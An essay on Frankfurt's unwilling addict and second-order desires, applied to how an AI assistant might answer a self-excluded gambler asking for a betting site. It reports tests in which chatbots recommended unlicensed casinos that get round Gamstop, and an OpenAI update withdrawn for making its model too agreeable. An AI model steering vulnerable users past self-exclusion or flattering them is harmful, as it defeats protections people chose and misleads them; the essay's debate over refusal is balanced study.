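# Second-order desires and the unwilling addict: which wants should an AI assistant serve?

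## The unwilling addict, and the question the case raises for AI assistants

In the philosophy of action, the unwilling addict is a person who craves a drug, takes it whenever the craving comes, and wishes that the craving did not move him. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced him in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), reprinted in Watson (1982), *Free Will*. Frankfurt used the case to explain what free will is, and later philosophers have argued over it largely as a problem about moral responsibility. *Recommended Selves* (2026), an essay on the systems that choose what people see online, treats digital addiction as the same kind of conflict. AI assistants raise the problem more directly, because a person can tell an assistant both what he wants and that he would rather not want it.

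### Orders of desire

Frankfurt starts from first-order desires, which are desires to do or not to do something, such as to place a bet. He uses "desire" so broadly that a person can want something without feeling any pull towards it, without knowing that he wants it, and even while believing that he does not. A person can also want two things that cannot both happen. An observer who knows that someone has a desire can therefore infer rather little about what he will do.

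Frankfurt uses the word "will" for the first-order desire that moves a person when he acts, or would move him if he acted. A person's will can therefore differ from his intention. If someone firmly intends to stay sober but his desire to drink moves him to drink anyway, his will is to drink.

People also have second-order desires, which are desires to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire. Among these, Frankfurt singles out the second-order volition, which is a desire that a certain first-order desire be the one that moves a person to act. His example of a physician shows why the distinction matters.

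The physician treats narcotics addicts by psychotherapy, and he thinks he would help them better if he understood what it is like to crave the drug. So he wants to have a real craving, one that inclines him to some extent to take the drug. But he does not want to take it, and he may even arrange things beforehand so that he could not satisfy the craving. He has a second-order desire, because he wants to have a certain desire, but he has no second-order volition, because he does not want that desire to become his will.

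The physician can want to crave the drug when he does not crave it at all, but a second-order volition is possible only where the first-order desire already exists. Frankfurt's example is a man who wants to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. This man must already want, to some degree, to concentrate on it. Frankfurt considered second-order volitions, not second-order desires in general, essential to being a person.

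### Three addicts

Frankfurt then describes three addicts. They share one physiological condition, and the craving has the same irresistible force in each of them.

The unwilling addict hates his addiction. He wants to take the drug and also wants to refrain, and he has a second-order volition: he wants the desire to refrain to be the one that determines what he does. He tries everything he can think of to resist the drug, but he always ends up taking it.

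Frankfurt uses "wanton" for a creature that has first-order desires but no second-order volitions. He puts all non-human animals, very young children and perhaps some adults in this class, and adults may act wantonly more or less often. A wanton addict may reason carefully about how to get the drug. Like the unwilling addict, he may both want it and want to avoid it, but he has no preference about which desire he acts on.

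The willing addict is delighted with his condition. If his craving began to fade, he would take steps to renew it.

In the 1971 paper, none of the three has a free will. Frankfurt holds that a person's will is free when he is free to have the will he wants. The unwilling addict has a will he does not want. The wanton lacks freedom only by default, since there is no will that he wants. The willing addict does have the will he wants, but he is not free in having it, because the craving would move him to take the drug whether or not he approved. Greenspan, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, notes that readers often miss this and assume Frankfurt requires only that a person's levels of desire agree. In *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right*, from lectures he gave in 2004, Frankfurt (2005) did describe a free will as a kind of unanimity between the governing desire and the higher-order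 volition, which seems to imply that the willing addict's will is free. Greenspan also corrects the misreading that a free will requires the craving to go away. A smoker who still longs for a cigarette, but does not light one because she does not want that longing to move her, has the will she wants.

Frankfurt separates moral responsibility from freedom of the will. He says that the willing addict, although his will is not free, takes the drug "of his own free will", meaning only that the desire that moves him is the one he wants to be moved by. For that reason the willing addict may be morally responsible for taking it. The 1971 paper never states outright that the unwilling addict is not responsible, but it suggests this, and Sripada (2017), in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, attributes the view to Frankfurt and defends it. The two cases interest Sripada because neither addict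 controls what he does. A theory that ties responsibility to control has to treat them alike, while a theory that ties it to whether an act expresses the person's self can excuse the unwilling addict but not the willing one. By 2004 Frankfurt was more explicit, holding that someone who renounces an inclination and struggles conscientiously against it is not responsible for what it makes him do, though he remains responsible for having brought the inclination about, if he did.

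Much of this depends on Frankfurt's stipulations that his addicts cannot resist and that each of the two who reflect has a settled attitude to the craving. Actual people fit these stipulations less neatly. Greenspan, recalling failed attempts to give up smoking while writing papers, thinks that a smoker who yields against her own resolve is still responsible, since she could have exercised some self-control at that moment. People who struggle through repeated relapses do not sound like the willing addict. Two drug users quoted in McConnell's *Is Addiction an Expression of One's Deep Self?* do not sound like the unwilling one. The first loved using, disliked only what came with it, and would have carried on if it had been possible to do so successfully. The second looked back on two years of heroin as among the best of a lifetime.

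### What Frankfurt did not claim

Frankfurt writes of the unwilling addict's craving and his wish to refrain that "both desires are his, to be sure". Whichever one wins, the addict acts on what is literally his own desire, not because of an outside force. By forming a second-order volition, he identifies himself with the wish to refrain and withdraws from the craving. This makes the wish "more truly his own", but the comparison implies that the craving is still his to some degree. So a helper who refuses the addict his drug refuses him something he wants, even on the account most sympathetic to refusing.

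Frankfurt says in a footnote that second-order volitions need not express a moral view. A person may be capricious and irresponsible in forming them, and may give no serious thought to what is at stake. They are evaluations only in the sense that they are preferences, and he places no essential restriction on the grounds for them. The theory does not require the higher-order attitude to be the wiser one. The addict's wish to be rid of his craving looks wise because most readers think heroin is bad for people, but a man who wanted, out of snobbery, to be rid of his love of dance music would have a will with the same structure.

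Watson asks where such attitudes come from. The citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, conditioned from birth to like their lot, might well have second-order volitions that govern what they do, but it would be odd to call them models of freedom. Watson also asks why a desire should gain authority merely by being about another desire, an objection Frankfurt tried several times to answer. In a related exercise, an instructor at Pomona College asks students to find a person who wishes he did not have a certain desire but would be freer if he acted on it.

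### From the addict's will to the helper's choice

Frankfurt asked when a person's will is free. Anyone the addict turns to for help must instead decide which of his desires to assist. A friend who is certain that his will is unfree might hide the drug, bring him a clean needle because she expects him to take the drug anyway, or decide that it is not her place to interfere. Frankfurt's account is consistent with all three choices.

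Learning that his will was free would not help her either. Frankfurt calls that kind of freedom "purely structural," because the fact that a person freely wills something doesn't show what he wants or whether he cares about it at all. Frankfurt's example is an idle inclination to flick away a crumb. In the same lectures, he comes close to giving advice. He says that a desire does not by itself give a person a reason to satisfy it. It gives him the problem of whether to identify with the desire or shut it out, and a desire he has shut out has no legitimate authority over him, however strong it is. But these claims are about the person's own reasons. Establishing what another person may do to him or withhold from him takes further argument, and still more if the helper is a company's product.

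In *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982), the economist Thomas Schelling considered people who want our help in restraining them later, against their wishes at that later time, and asked, "how do we decide which side we are on?" His examples include drinking, smoking and gambling. He thought the familiar cases were easy. When a person who is trying to quit smoking begs for a cigarette, a friend may hand one over but feel some guilt, and any obligation the friend feels is usually to the earlier self who asked for help.

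Schelling was less comfortable with the reasons. Some attempts to quit are so likely to fail that giving up might be better than a fruitless struggle. A daughter who starves herself to be thin is also resisting an appetite, but few people would side with her resistance. Schelling also distrusted his own impartiality. He noticed that he wrote about people who refuse to get out of bed only when he was awake, so nobody argued for the self who prefers to stay in bed. If helpers sympathize with whichever side they already approve of, a case that seems easy to them may not be, and their impression is weak evidence that it is.

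Schelling's picture also differs from Frankfurt's in when the person objects to the craving, which matters for anyone who has to respond to a request. Frankfurt's unwilling addict rejects the craving while it moves him. Schelling describes people who behave as if two selves took turns in command, so a person may have no objection to a cigarette while he is asking for it.

### A gambler at one in the morning

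In a hypothetical case, a man has excluded himself from licensed betting sites and told his AI assistant that he wants to stop gambling. At one in the morning, he asks it for the odds on a match and for a site that will take his bet.

Under self-exclusion schemes such as Gamstop in the United Kingdom and Oasis in Germany, a person registers once, and every locally licensed online operator must then turn him away. Schelling had complained that the law gave people almost no means of binding themselves against their own later wishes. These schemes are only a partial exception, because they don't cover unlicensed sites, which would still take the man's bet. An evaluation for Gamstop found that around 8% of its users had bet with unlicensed operators, according to SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market* (2025).

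His request is realistic, and so is the chance that an assistant would grant it. *AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) reports a two-week test of seven chatbots in ten European countries. When asked for the top ten online casinos not on Gamstop, all seven recommended sites that could be used to get round the scheme, though ChatGPT added a warning that players must do their own safety checks. *Dutch Study Finds All 10 AI Assistants Named Unlicensed Casinos* (Tupikova, 2026) describes a test seven months later, in which a Dutch certification body for gambling affiliates put nine questions to ten assistants. Every assistant named a casino without a Dutch licence. The prompts that Peigné and Portocarrero quote contain only a request, whereas the invented gambler has also said that he wants to stop. The difficulty is deciding how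 much weight that earlier statement should have.

He may be an unwilling addict in Frankfurt's sense, who at one in the morning still wants to be moved by his desire to stop but is losing the struggle. He may, like Schelling's quitter, side with the opposing desire for the night. His second-order desires may conflict, in which case, on Frankfurt's view, he is in danger of having no second-order volition. Or he may resemble the drug user McConnell quotes, and have meant by "stop" only that he wanted to stop losing money. The assistant has the same two messages in each case, and what he does next will not show which is true, because behaviour is a poor guide to second-order desires.

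There are four main answers to what it should do.

- It should serve his choice, and give him the odds and the site, because that is what he is now asking for.
- It should serve the desire he endorses, the one that on reflection he wants to be moved by, and so help him not to bet.
- It should serve what he values or cares about, whether or not that takes the form of a desire about his desires.
- It should reduce harm, and try to make the night less damaging for him without ruling on which of his desires to favour.

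## The view that assistants should serve what people ask for and choose

On this view, the assistant gives the gambler the odds and the site. Its defenders hold that a competent adult decides how to spend his own money, and that his request is better evidence of what he wants than an assistant's theory about him. They can accept that the bet may be bad for him and that he may regret it in the morning. Few people would object in ordinary cases. If someone who mentioned a diet last week asks for a cake recipe, the assistant should supply it.

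Addiction looks like an exception because many people doubt that an addicted person is choosing at all. The strongest case for serving an addicted person's choice therefore includes an argument that the person is choosing. Some economists argue that addiction can be part of a consistent plan, and some philosophers argue that addictive desires are ordinary appetites, only stronger.

### Addiction as a plan

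The economists Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, claimed that even strong addictions are usually rational. They meant that an addicted person has stable preferences and takes the future into account when he tries to satisfy them. In their model, a person's utility (his well-being, roughly) at time *t* depends on three quantities:

u(t) = u[y(t), c(t), S(t)]

Here *c* is his present consumption of the addictive good, *y* is his consumption of everything else, and *S* is a stock that his past consumption of the good has left behind. In the simplest version the stock changes according to

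dS/dt = c − δS

Consumption adds to the stock, which decays at the rate δ. If he consumes nothing, the effects of his past consumption wear off, and if he consumes δS, the stock stays level.

When a good is harmful, a larger stock lowers his well-being, for example by damaging his health, and may lower his earnings. It also makes another unit of the good more attractive to him. A heavy smoker can therefore be worse off than a non-smoker and still gain more from the next cigarette.

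A person who looks ahead counts a cigarette's future harm as part of its cost. Becker and Murphy call the market price plus the money value of that harm the full price. The full price can rise as past consumption accumulates, so a good is addictive for someone only if its attraction grows faster than its full price. Whether it does depends on the person as well as the good. Becker and Murphy apply the same analysis to jogging and religion.

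When the attraction is strong enough, there is a tipping point. Above it, a person consumes more than enough to replace what decays, so his stock grows and he consumes still more. Below it, his stock shrinks until he abstains. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man's stock decays by a tenth each week and that his tipping point is a stock of 40, which four drinks a week would maintain. At a stock of 30 he has fewer than three drinks a week, so he is on his way to giving up. Then his marriage ends, and for a while he has eight drinks a week. After about five weeks his stock passes 50. When the worst of the distress is over he cuts back sharply, but with a stock of 50 he wants more than five drinks a week, so his stock keeps rising until it settles at a higher level.

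This man considered the future consequences of his drinking throughout. Drinking was the best plan he had, first because of his distress and then because of the stock of past drinking it left him with. Becker and Murphy's examples are teenagers under pressure from their friends and soldiers under stress in Vietnam. They note that most of the veterans who had become addicted there stopped after they came home, though many did not and others moved from drugs to alcohol.

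The drinker may sincerely wish he had never started drinking heavily, and he would have been better off without the divorce and the stock it left. But he can regret how he got here and still have no better option now. Becker and Murphy accept that many addicts are unhappy, but argue that they would be even unhappier if someone stopped them from consuming. *Rational Addiction with Learning and Regret* (Orphanides and Zervos, 1995) gives regret a larger role. In its model, people do not know beforehand how susceptible they are, and some find out only after they are hooked, even though trying the drug may have been a reasonable gamble.

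Becker and Murphy compare smokers and drinkers who claim that they "want to but cannot" stop with single people who want to marry but are unable to. On their account, both will make the change when they find a way to make the long-term benefits exceed the short-term losses by enough. Repeated failures are to be expected while people are still looking for a method that suits them. Frankfurt's unwilling addict becomes someone who has not yet found a way to make quitting worthwhile. The model has no separate place for his second-order volition, only a single ranking of the futures open to him.

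The economists Gruber and Kőszegi explain in *Is Addiction "Rational"?* that if Becker and Murphy are right, the best regulation of an addictive good depends only on the harm its users do to others. An assistant that followed the same principle would give the gambler what he asked for, at least if doing so harmed nobody else.

However, the theory fits this gambler badly. Becker and Murphy contrast it with accounts like Schelling's, in which one side of a person makes commitments to restrain the other. In their model, a person's present and future behaviour follow one consistent plan. A man who expected to follow such a plan would have little reason to bar himself from every licensed betting site, since he could choose not to bet. The gambler's registration is stronger evidence against this reading than his remark that he wants to stop, because registering took away some of his options.

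### The evidence from prices, and from milk

Becker and Murphy point to smokers' response to health news. In the eleven years after the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking in 1964, cigarette consumption per person fell by 34%. Smoking among men aged 21 to 24 fell by over a third between 1964 and 1975, although most of the harm they were avoiding lay decades ahead. Smokers also respond to prices, and Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that a permanent 10% price rise reduces cigarette consumption by about 6% in the long run. Chaloupka (1990), in *Rational Addictive Behavior and Cigarette Smoking*, found that more addicted smokers respond more to price in the long run than less addicted ones.

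Much of this evidence concerns whole populations, which include people who might have started smoking but did not. Becker and Murphy similarly concede that when a higher liquor tax reduces deaths from cirrhosis, either heavy drinkers are cutting down or fewer people are becoming heavy drinkers.

Foresight is also hard to detect in such data. In the standard test, economists check whether consumption in one period rises with consumption in the periods before and after it. A link with past consumption suggests reinforcement, meaning that past consumption encourages more, while a link with future consumption suggests planning, since a smoker who expects to quit soon has less reason to keep up the habit now. Auld and Grootendorst (2004), in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction*, applied the test to milk, eggs and oranges, and all three appeared rationally addictive. In the Canadian data,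 milk appeared more addictive than cigarettes.

Auld and Grootendorst used simulations to find out why. When consumption of a good changes slowly, each year's figure is close to those for the years before and after, and researchers using the test can mistake that similarity for foresight. Small errors in how they treat prices can have the same effect. Auld and Grootendorst concluded that researchers will often be unable to distinguish rational addiction from mere persistence using data on consumption over time.

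Dragone and Raggi (2020), in *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox*, think the test is at fault, not the theory. They looked for a response to future prices instead of a link with future consumption. On the same Canadian data, people then seemed to drink milk out of habit, without foresight, while their smoking still fitted the theory. Gruber and Kőszegi found that smokers cut back when a state announces a tax rise, before it takes effect, which also suggests that smokers respond to future prices.

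There is fair evidence that smokers, as a group, anticipate the future. But Dragone and Raggi acknowledge that a version of the theory in which people have self-control problems makes the same kind of predictions, and that no sharp test of consumption data distinguishes the two. Someone may foresee a price rise, smoke less because of it, and still smoke more than he planned. An assistant deciding whether to go along with a request would need to know whether the person is following his plan or failing to, which cannot be determined from these data.

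### Strong appetites

The philosophers Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu defend addicted people's choices without assuming that anyone follows an optimal plan. In *A Liberal Account of Addiction* (2010), they argue that addictive desires are strong but ordinary desires for pleasure, like those for food or sex. They say we do not know whether an addicted person values anything more than satisfying these desires, or whether he lacks autonomy when he satisfies them. They would presume that he acts autonomously until there is evidence that he does not.

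Foddy and Savulescu think that disapproval has distorted the usual theories of addiction. For example, a mountaineer may lose fingers, savings and a marriage to climbing, and people will say that she loves the mountains, but they are likely to treat similar sacrifices by a heroin user as proof that he has lost control. The account's emphasis on pleasure is a weak point, since a craving can grow while the pleasure does not. But the claim about autonomy can hold without it, because a desire may be resistible whether or not satisfying it is pleasant.

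Evidence that addicted people can resist comes partly from those who stop. The psychologist Gene Heyman, in *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009), drew on large American surveys in which most people who had ever been dependent on an illegal drug had stopped being dependent, usually without treatment. Many gave ordinary reasons for stopping, such as money and family. Heyman concluded that addicted people act voluntarily, but not that they choose well, and he still calls addiction a disorder in his title.

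The neuroscientist Carl Hart tested the choice more directly, in experiments that John Tierney described in the *New York Times* article *The Rational Choices of Crack Addicts* (2013). Crack users lived on a hospital ward for several weeks. Each morning a nurse gave them a sample dose, which varied in size from day to day, and they smoked it blindfolded so they couldn't see how large it was. Several times later in the day, they could choose between another dose of the same size and a $5 reward, in cash or as a shop voucher, that they would collect only when they left the hospital. They usually chose the drug when the dose was large, but often gave up a smaller dose for the $5. When Hart raised the reward to $20, every participant took the money, as did every methamphetamine user in a similar experiment.

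Researchers who give people cocaine usually recruit users who are not seeking treatment, so Hart's participants may have included few people like the unwilling addict. Evidence about people who do want to stop comes from contingency management, a treatment that rewards patients for negative drug tests. *Incentives Improve Outcome in Outpatient Behavioral Treatment of Cocaine Dependence* (1994), by Higgins and colleagues, reports a trial in which 40 cocaine-dependent adults received counselling and half could also earn vouchers for cocaine-free urine samples. Three-quarters of the voucher group completed the 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40% of the others. The voucher group's longest continuous period without cocaine averaged 11.7 weeks, compared with 6.0 for the others.

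These results are hard to reconcile with Frankfurt's premise that the craving is irresistible, if the premise is meant to describe typical addicts. A person who will set a craving aside in return for $20, payable weeks later, can resist it in at least some circumstances. But he may be much less able to resist it at home, with only his own resolve to help him, than on a ward where he is offered money. Koepke (2022), in *Responsibility and Addiction*, rejects the view that addiction is an irresistible compulsion and notes that addicted people plan and respond to incentives. Koepke also holds that severe addiction can impair control, because constant wanting and distracted attention wear down a person's resistance even when he despises what he is about to do.

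Frankfurt needed the premise only to build his case, so his distinction between the three addicts holds even if no actual craving is irresistible. The experiments with money weaken one argument for overruling an addict, that he cannot help what he is doing. They do not weaken the argument that he rejects the desire that moves him, because someone can reject a desire he is able to resist, as Greenspan's smoker does.

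### Whether a compulsive gambler can consent

If addictive desires are ordinary appetites, an addicted person should be able to give valid consent. Foddy and Savulescu argued this in *Addiction and Autonomy* (2006) about heroin users who agree to be prescribed heroin. They think a desire undermines consent only if it is irresistible, and they deny that the desire for heroin is irresistible.

The English courts had to decide a related question when RTM, a problem gambler whose name they have withheld, sued Sky Betting and Gaming. He argued, among other things, that he had not consented to the company's marketing or to its use of cookies, the small files that track a visitor's activity online. According to The Guardian, he lost £46,000 and received at least 1,389 marketing emails in 2017 and 2018. The company's records showed that he had ticked the relevant boxes in 2018. He did not remember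 doing so, and said that if he did, it would have been to make the material go away.

In January 2025, Mrs Justice Collins Rice ruled in RTM's favour in the High Court. The Court of Appeal overturned her decision in *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), which quotes her reasoning at length. She accepted that RTM had the legal capacity to consent, that he had acted deliberately, and that he wanted the marketing and perhaps even craved it. But she found that he had given no real thought to what he was agreeing to, and that his gambling problem had impaired his autonomy. She concluded that his consent was not distinct from "the uncontrolled craving to gamble", so he had not given it freely enough. She thought the case might be finely balanced. Her ruling covered the marketing and the use of his data, and did not invalidate his bets.

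The Court of Appeal unanimously rejected that reasoning in April 2026, for the purposes of data protection law. The reasoning implied that a man can want something and take deliberate steps to get it without consenting in the sense the law requires. Lord Justice Warby held that a person consents by an outward act. A court must decide whether that act was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous by looking at what passed between the parties and at their general relationship, not at what was in the individual's mind. Warby added that the law generally treats even irrational decisions as binding when the person making them has capacity.

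The appeal decision supports taking people at their word, though its reasons have little to do with whether compulsive gamblers choose freely. Warby was largely concerned with what a business can know about its customers. Even a good consent form could not rule out that a customer had a hidden addiction or was being blackmailed, and he doubted that Parliament or the European legislators meant to make compliance impossible. He also found that the company had not had a fair chance to answer the judge's analysis, which RTM had never put forward.

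The hypothetical gambler has told his assistant that he wants to stop, so the assistant knows something that a betting firm might not. Sky Betting and the Information Commissioner, the data protection regulator, both argued that what a firm knows about a customer's addiction should count in deciding whether he consented. The Court of Appeal refused to make that knowledge part of the test for consent. But Warby suggested, without having to decide either point, that if a customer disclosed a condition that cast real doubt on his ability to choose freely, his agreement might not count as unambiguous, or it might be unfair to keep using his data.

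A gambling operator's obligations can also depend on what it knows about a customer. In a briefing on the Court of Appeal's decision in *Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)*, the law firm Clifford Chance (2025) concludes that operators owe their customers no general duty of care, but must intervene when they know, or ought to know, of problem gambling.

The dispute over RTM's consent has reached the UK Supreme Court. In *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026), he asks, among other questions, whether consent is purely objective or has a subjective element. The justices granted him permission to appeal in part on 28 September 2026.

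### What the assistant would do for the gambler

An assistant that served the gambler's choice would give him the odds and the site, along with facts that bear on the decision, such as that the site has no licence and that he may have nowhere to complain if it keeps his winnings. It might remind him once that he had said he wanted to stop. If he repeated the request, the assistant would do as he asked without a lecture. If he asked the next day for help with blocking software or treatment, it would work just as hard on that.

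His request for the odds is easier to defend than his request for the site, because the odds are public and he has never asked anyone to keep them from him. He did choose to have betting operators turn him away, and the assistant would be helping him undo that choice by giving him the site. A defender can reply that the latest choice always counts, but then nobody could bind himself against a later wish, which is the gap in the law that Schelling complained about. If a person's choice to be bound also deserves respect, the gambler has made two conflicting choices, and an assistant instructed to serve his choice cannot tell from that instruction which one to serve.

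Critics will say that such an assistant abandons him when he most needs help. Its defenders can answer that refusing does little to help him. A friend who refuses can stay up with him until morning, but an assistant that refuses may only send him to a search engine and teach him not to mention his gambling to the assistant again. Any policy of refusing people who seem compelled will also refuse some who simply like to bet. Defenders can add Schelling's worry that helpers tend to side with whichever of a person's wishes they already approve of.

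These are good reasons against a flat refusal, but the claim that he would find a site anyway fits poorly with the incentive experiments. If a $5 voucher can lead a crack user to give up a dose, a few minutes of searching might put off some gamblers, and an assistant that saves them the search makes the bet more likely. Someone who relies on those experiments to show that addicted people can choose should accept that the assistant's help affects what they choose. The defender can still say that the gambler has a right to lose his own money, even if the assistant's help makes him more likely to lose it.

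## The view that assistants should serve the desires people endorse

The second answer is that assistants should help with the desire a person endorses, not the one he has rejected. A friend who knew the gambler had barred himself from betting sites would probably not find him a new one, and she might say she was refusing for his sake. This view extends her reasoning to assistants. The argument has three premises.

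1. A helper acts for the person, not for whichever of his desires is strongest at the time.
2. A person who does not want a craving to move him has taken a side against it.
3. Anyone who helps to satisfy the craving is therefore helping with something that the person himself opposes.

So the helper has reason not to indulge the gambler's craving and to support the desire he endorses. This does not depend on what the helper thinks of gambling. A friend who saw no harm in betting would reach the same conclusion about this man, but would have no such reason to refuse someone who enjoyed betting and had no wish to stop.

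The second premise is the most doubtful. Watson's objection to the authority of second-order desires applies to it, and it may seem obvious only because of the example. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, describes Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she did not. Many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self. Knobe compares this case with a reversed version and denies that the order of her desires is what matters. If that is right, people who side with Sandra's wish to stop may be responding partly to their own opinion of heroin. Schelling suspected the same of helpers in general.

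A reason not to help someone get something also doesn't justify stopping him from getting it. The friend can decline to look for a betting site, but she would need a further argument to justify lying to him about the match or taking his phone.

### What recommender systems miss

The philosopher Étienne Brown applies Frankfurt's idea to software in *Recommended Selves*, which argues that the systems that choose what people see online frustrate their users' second-order desires, and do so by design. Brown discusses two parts of authenticity, or being true to oneself. The first, which comes from Frankfurt, is acting on motives one endorses. The second is self-understanding, because a person has to know or work out what she endorses before she can act on it. Brown imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and would rather be a painter. She wants to be a lawyer enough to go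 to work every day, but she does not endorse that desire.

A recommender system gives each item a score and shows the items with the highest scores first. Brown reproduces a simplified scoring rule for a social media feed:

Value = 1·Pr(like) + 3·Pr(comment) + 10·Pr(share) + 4·(expected viewing time) − 6·Pr(fake account) − 7·Pr(low-quality news) − 10·Pr(clickbait)

Pr(like) is the estimated probability that the user will like the item, and Pr(clickbait) is the estimated probability that it is clickbait. The first four terms are predictions of what the user will do, and the last three reflect the platform's own quality standards, but none measures whether the user wants to be someone who watches such things.

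Brown objects that the behaviour in the first four terms is poor evidence of what people endorse. Suppose someone stops scrolling and a video plays for twelve seconds. She may enjoy such videos and want more of them. The video may have caught her eye even though she thinks such videos are a waste of time. She may have watched it because she hated it, or not watched it at all because her husband had started talking to her. The system records the same twelve seconds each time, and if it learns only from them, it will probably show her more videos like it.

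Nick Schuster and Seth Lazar, whom Brown quotes, make a related argument about clickbait. In their example, a person tends to click on headlines about what a 1990s star looks like now, but has a second-order preference not to have that tendency, because she cares about being productive, having accurate information and limiting her screen time. Since her second-order preference depends on these other concerns, one could ask whether they should guide a helper instead.

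Brown shows that behaviour can mislead, but not how often it does. Brown proposes that platforms ask people what they want by surveying them, letting them choose feeds curated by outside organisations, or letting them tell a conversational system what they would like to see. Brown acknowledges that many users ignore the controls they already have. An AI assistant is better placed because people tell it things as they use it. The gambler has already told his assistant that he wants to stop, but the assistant still needs a way to decide between that statement and his request.

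Asking also has a drawback, because people do not always know what they endorse until something prompts them to think about it. Ellie House, a BBC journalist, realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist it described as "sapphic". If she had needed to ask for everything in advance, Brown points out, she would probably not have asked for these. An assistant that served only the desires people had already endorsed could keep them from discovering others.

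### Rankings of rankings

Economists often describe a person by a single ranking of his options, as Becker and Murphy did with their addict. The economist Amartya Sen criticised this habit in "Rational Fools" (1977), in a passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces. He objected that economists expect one ranking to reflect a person's interests, represent his welfare, summarise his idea of what should be done and describe what he actually chooses. Sen wrote that someone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". He proposed that people can also rank the rankings. A man may have one ranking that fits his choices and another that fits his idea of how to live, and he may place the second above the first.

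The philosopher Richard Jeffrey had made a similar proposal in 1974, following Frankfurt. In Jeffrey's decision theory, people have preferences about which propositions are true. One such proposition is that a man prefers smoking to abstaining, so he can also have a preference about whether that is true.

An example with two options shows how this works. Let B be betting tonight and N be not betting, and let X ≻ Y mean that the man prefers X to Y. If we ignore ties, he can have only one of two preferences, B ≻ N or N ≻ B. An unwilling gambler has this pair:

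B ≻ N

(N ≻ B) ≻ (B ≻ N)

The unwilling gambler prefers betting to not betting, but he would rather be someone who preferred not to bet. These preferences do not contradict each other, because the first is between two actions and the second is between two states of mind. A willing gambler prefers to bet and wants to have that preference. A wanton prefers to bet but does not care whether he has that preference.

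In decision theory, a person's preference usually determines which of two available options they choose. Preferring to have a certain preference is therefore closer to Frankfurt's second-order volition than to a second-order desire in general. Frankfurt's physician wants to feel a craving for the drug, but he does not want to prefer taking it.

A serious objection to the model is that, on plausible assumptions, a minimally rational person must prefer the first-order preferences she actually has. If preferences matter only because of what they lead people to do, then a gambler who prefers to bet, all things considered, should also prefer to have the preference that leads him to bet. He could not rationally wish that he preferred not to bet, so no rational person could be an unwilling gambler. Yet a smoker who wishes he did not prefer to smoke hardly seems to have made a mistake in logic.

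The unwilling gambler can still be rational if some part of this reasoning does not apply to him. His preference for betting may do harm even on nights when he does not bet, for example by keeping him awake or upsetting his wife. He may also rank his possible preferences by a different standard from the one behind his choices, such as a moral one, as Sen's proposal allows. Or his craving may be only a pull that competes with his preferences, not a preference in the decision theorist's sense.

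These replies do not all support the same kind of help. If he minds having the preference to bet, he has a reason to get rid of it, perhaps through treatment. It is less clear that he has a reason to go without a bet tonight, while he still has that preference. An assistant could then serve his second-order preference by helping him find a therapist, but it could not use the model to decide whether to name the betting site.

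Another formal account raises a problem for refusal. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2025) studies people who value the act of choosing as well as what they get. Someone prefers "preferring x to y" if she values willingly giving up y for x more than she values giving up x for y. A newer version, *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and Choices* (Ji, 2026), begins with a wife who is upset about the undone dishes. Her husband asks why she didn't tell him to do them, and she answers that he should want to. Clean dishes are only part of what she wants. Similarly, the gambler may want to turn down a bet that he could have placed. If the assistant refuses him, he gets a night without betting, but he hasn't turned down a bet himself.

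### What developers say they want

AI companies have written rules that lean towards endorsed desires, at least in how people use their assistants. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, published in January 2026, describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its assistant, Claude. Anthropic does not want Claude to encourage engagement or reliance that is against a person's real interest, but it regards reliance as acceptable when the person would endorse it on reflection. Claude can simply supply code to someone who doesn't want to learn how to write it, but the case is different for someone who has said he wants to improve his own skills. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not because they feel compelled to.

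This is close to Frankfurt's idea, but Frankfurt's addict has already decided which desire he wants to act on. Under Anthropic's test, Claude may have to predict what a person would endorse on reflection when he may never have thought about it. The constitution also gives weight to autonomy. When someone wants help with a legal activity that endangers only himself, Anthropic thinks Claude should generally lean towards respecting his choice. One could cite that passage to argue that the gambler should have his site. One could also argue for refusal from the passage on reflection, if it covers reliance on betting as well as reliance on Claude.

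Anthropic calls the constitution the final authority on its vision for Claude and uses it in training, but warns that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section on users' real-world ties to its counterpart, the Model Spec, to discourage isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant.

Two months earlier, OpenAI had said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for, and that spending less time in ChatGPT was often a sign that it had worked. The company had also withdrawn an update that made the model too agreeable. It then changed how it used feedback and began improving its measures of long-term usefulness, so as not to rely only on whether people liked an answer at the time.

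These aims fit an ordinary user better than an unwilling one. At one in the morning, the gambler has come for a betting site. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, reasoning that they come back because ChatGPT is useful. Some do, but people also return to things they wish they could leave alone, and counting visits does not distinguish between these reasons.

In the same statement, OpenAI announced reminders during long sessions that ask whether this is a good time for a break. The user can click "Keep chatting" or "This was helpful", which gives him a moment to consider what he wants and leaves the decision with him. Similarly, if someone asks whether to leave her boyfriend, OpenAI says ChatGPT should help her think it through without giving her the answer. But the company's overall test is whether its staff would feel reassured if someone they loved turned to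 ChatGPT for support. The gambler may not endorse what reassures the people who love him.

### Asking to be refused

A person can partly settle in advance which of his desires an assistant should serve. Suppose the gambler had written to his assistant at noon, "If I ask for a betting site tonight, refuse, whatever I say." He would have made an advance commitment, an arrangement by which a person limits his own later choices. The assistant would learn much more from this message than from his remark that he wants to stop, because he foresees the later request and says which of his two wishes should count.

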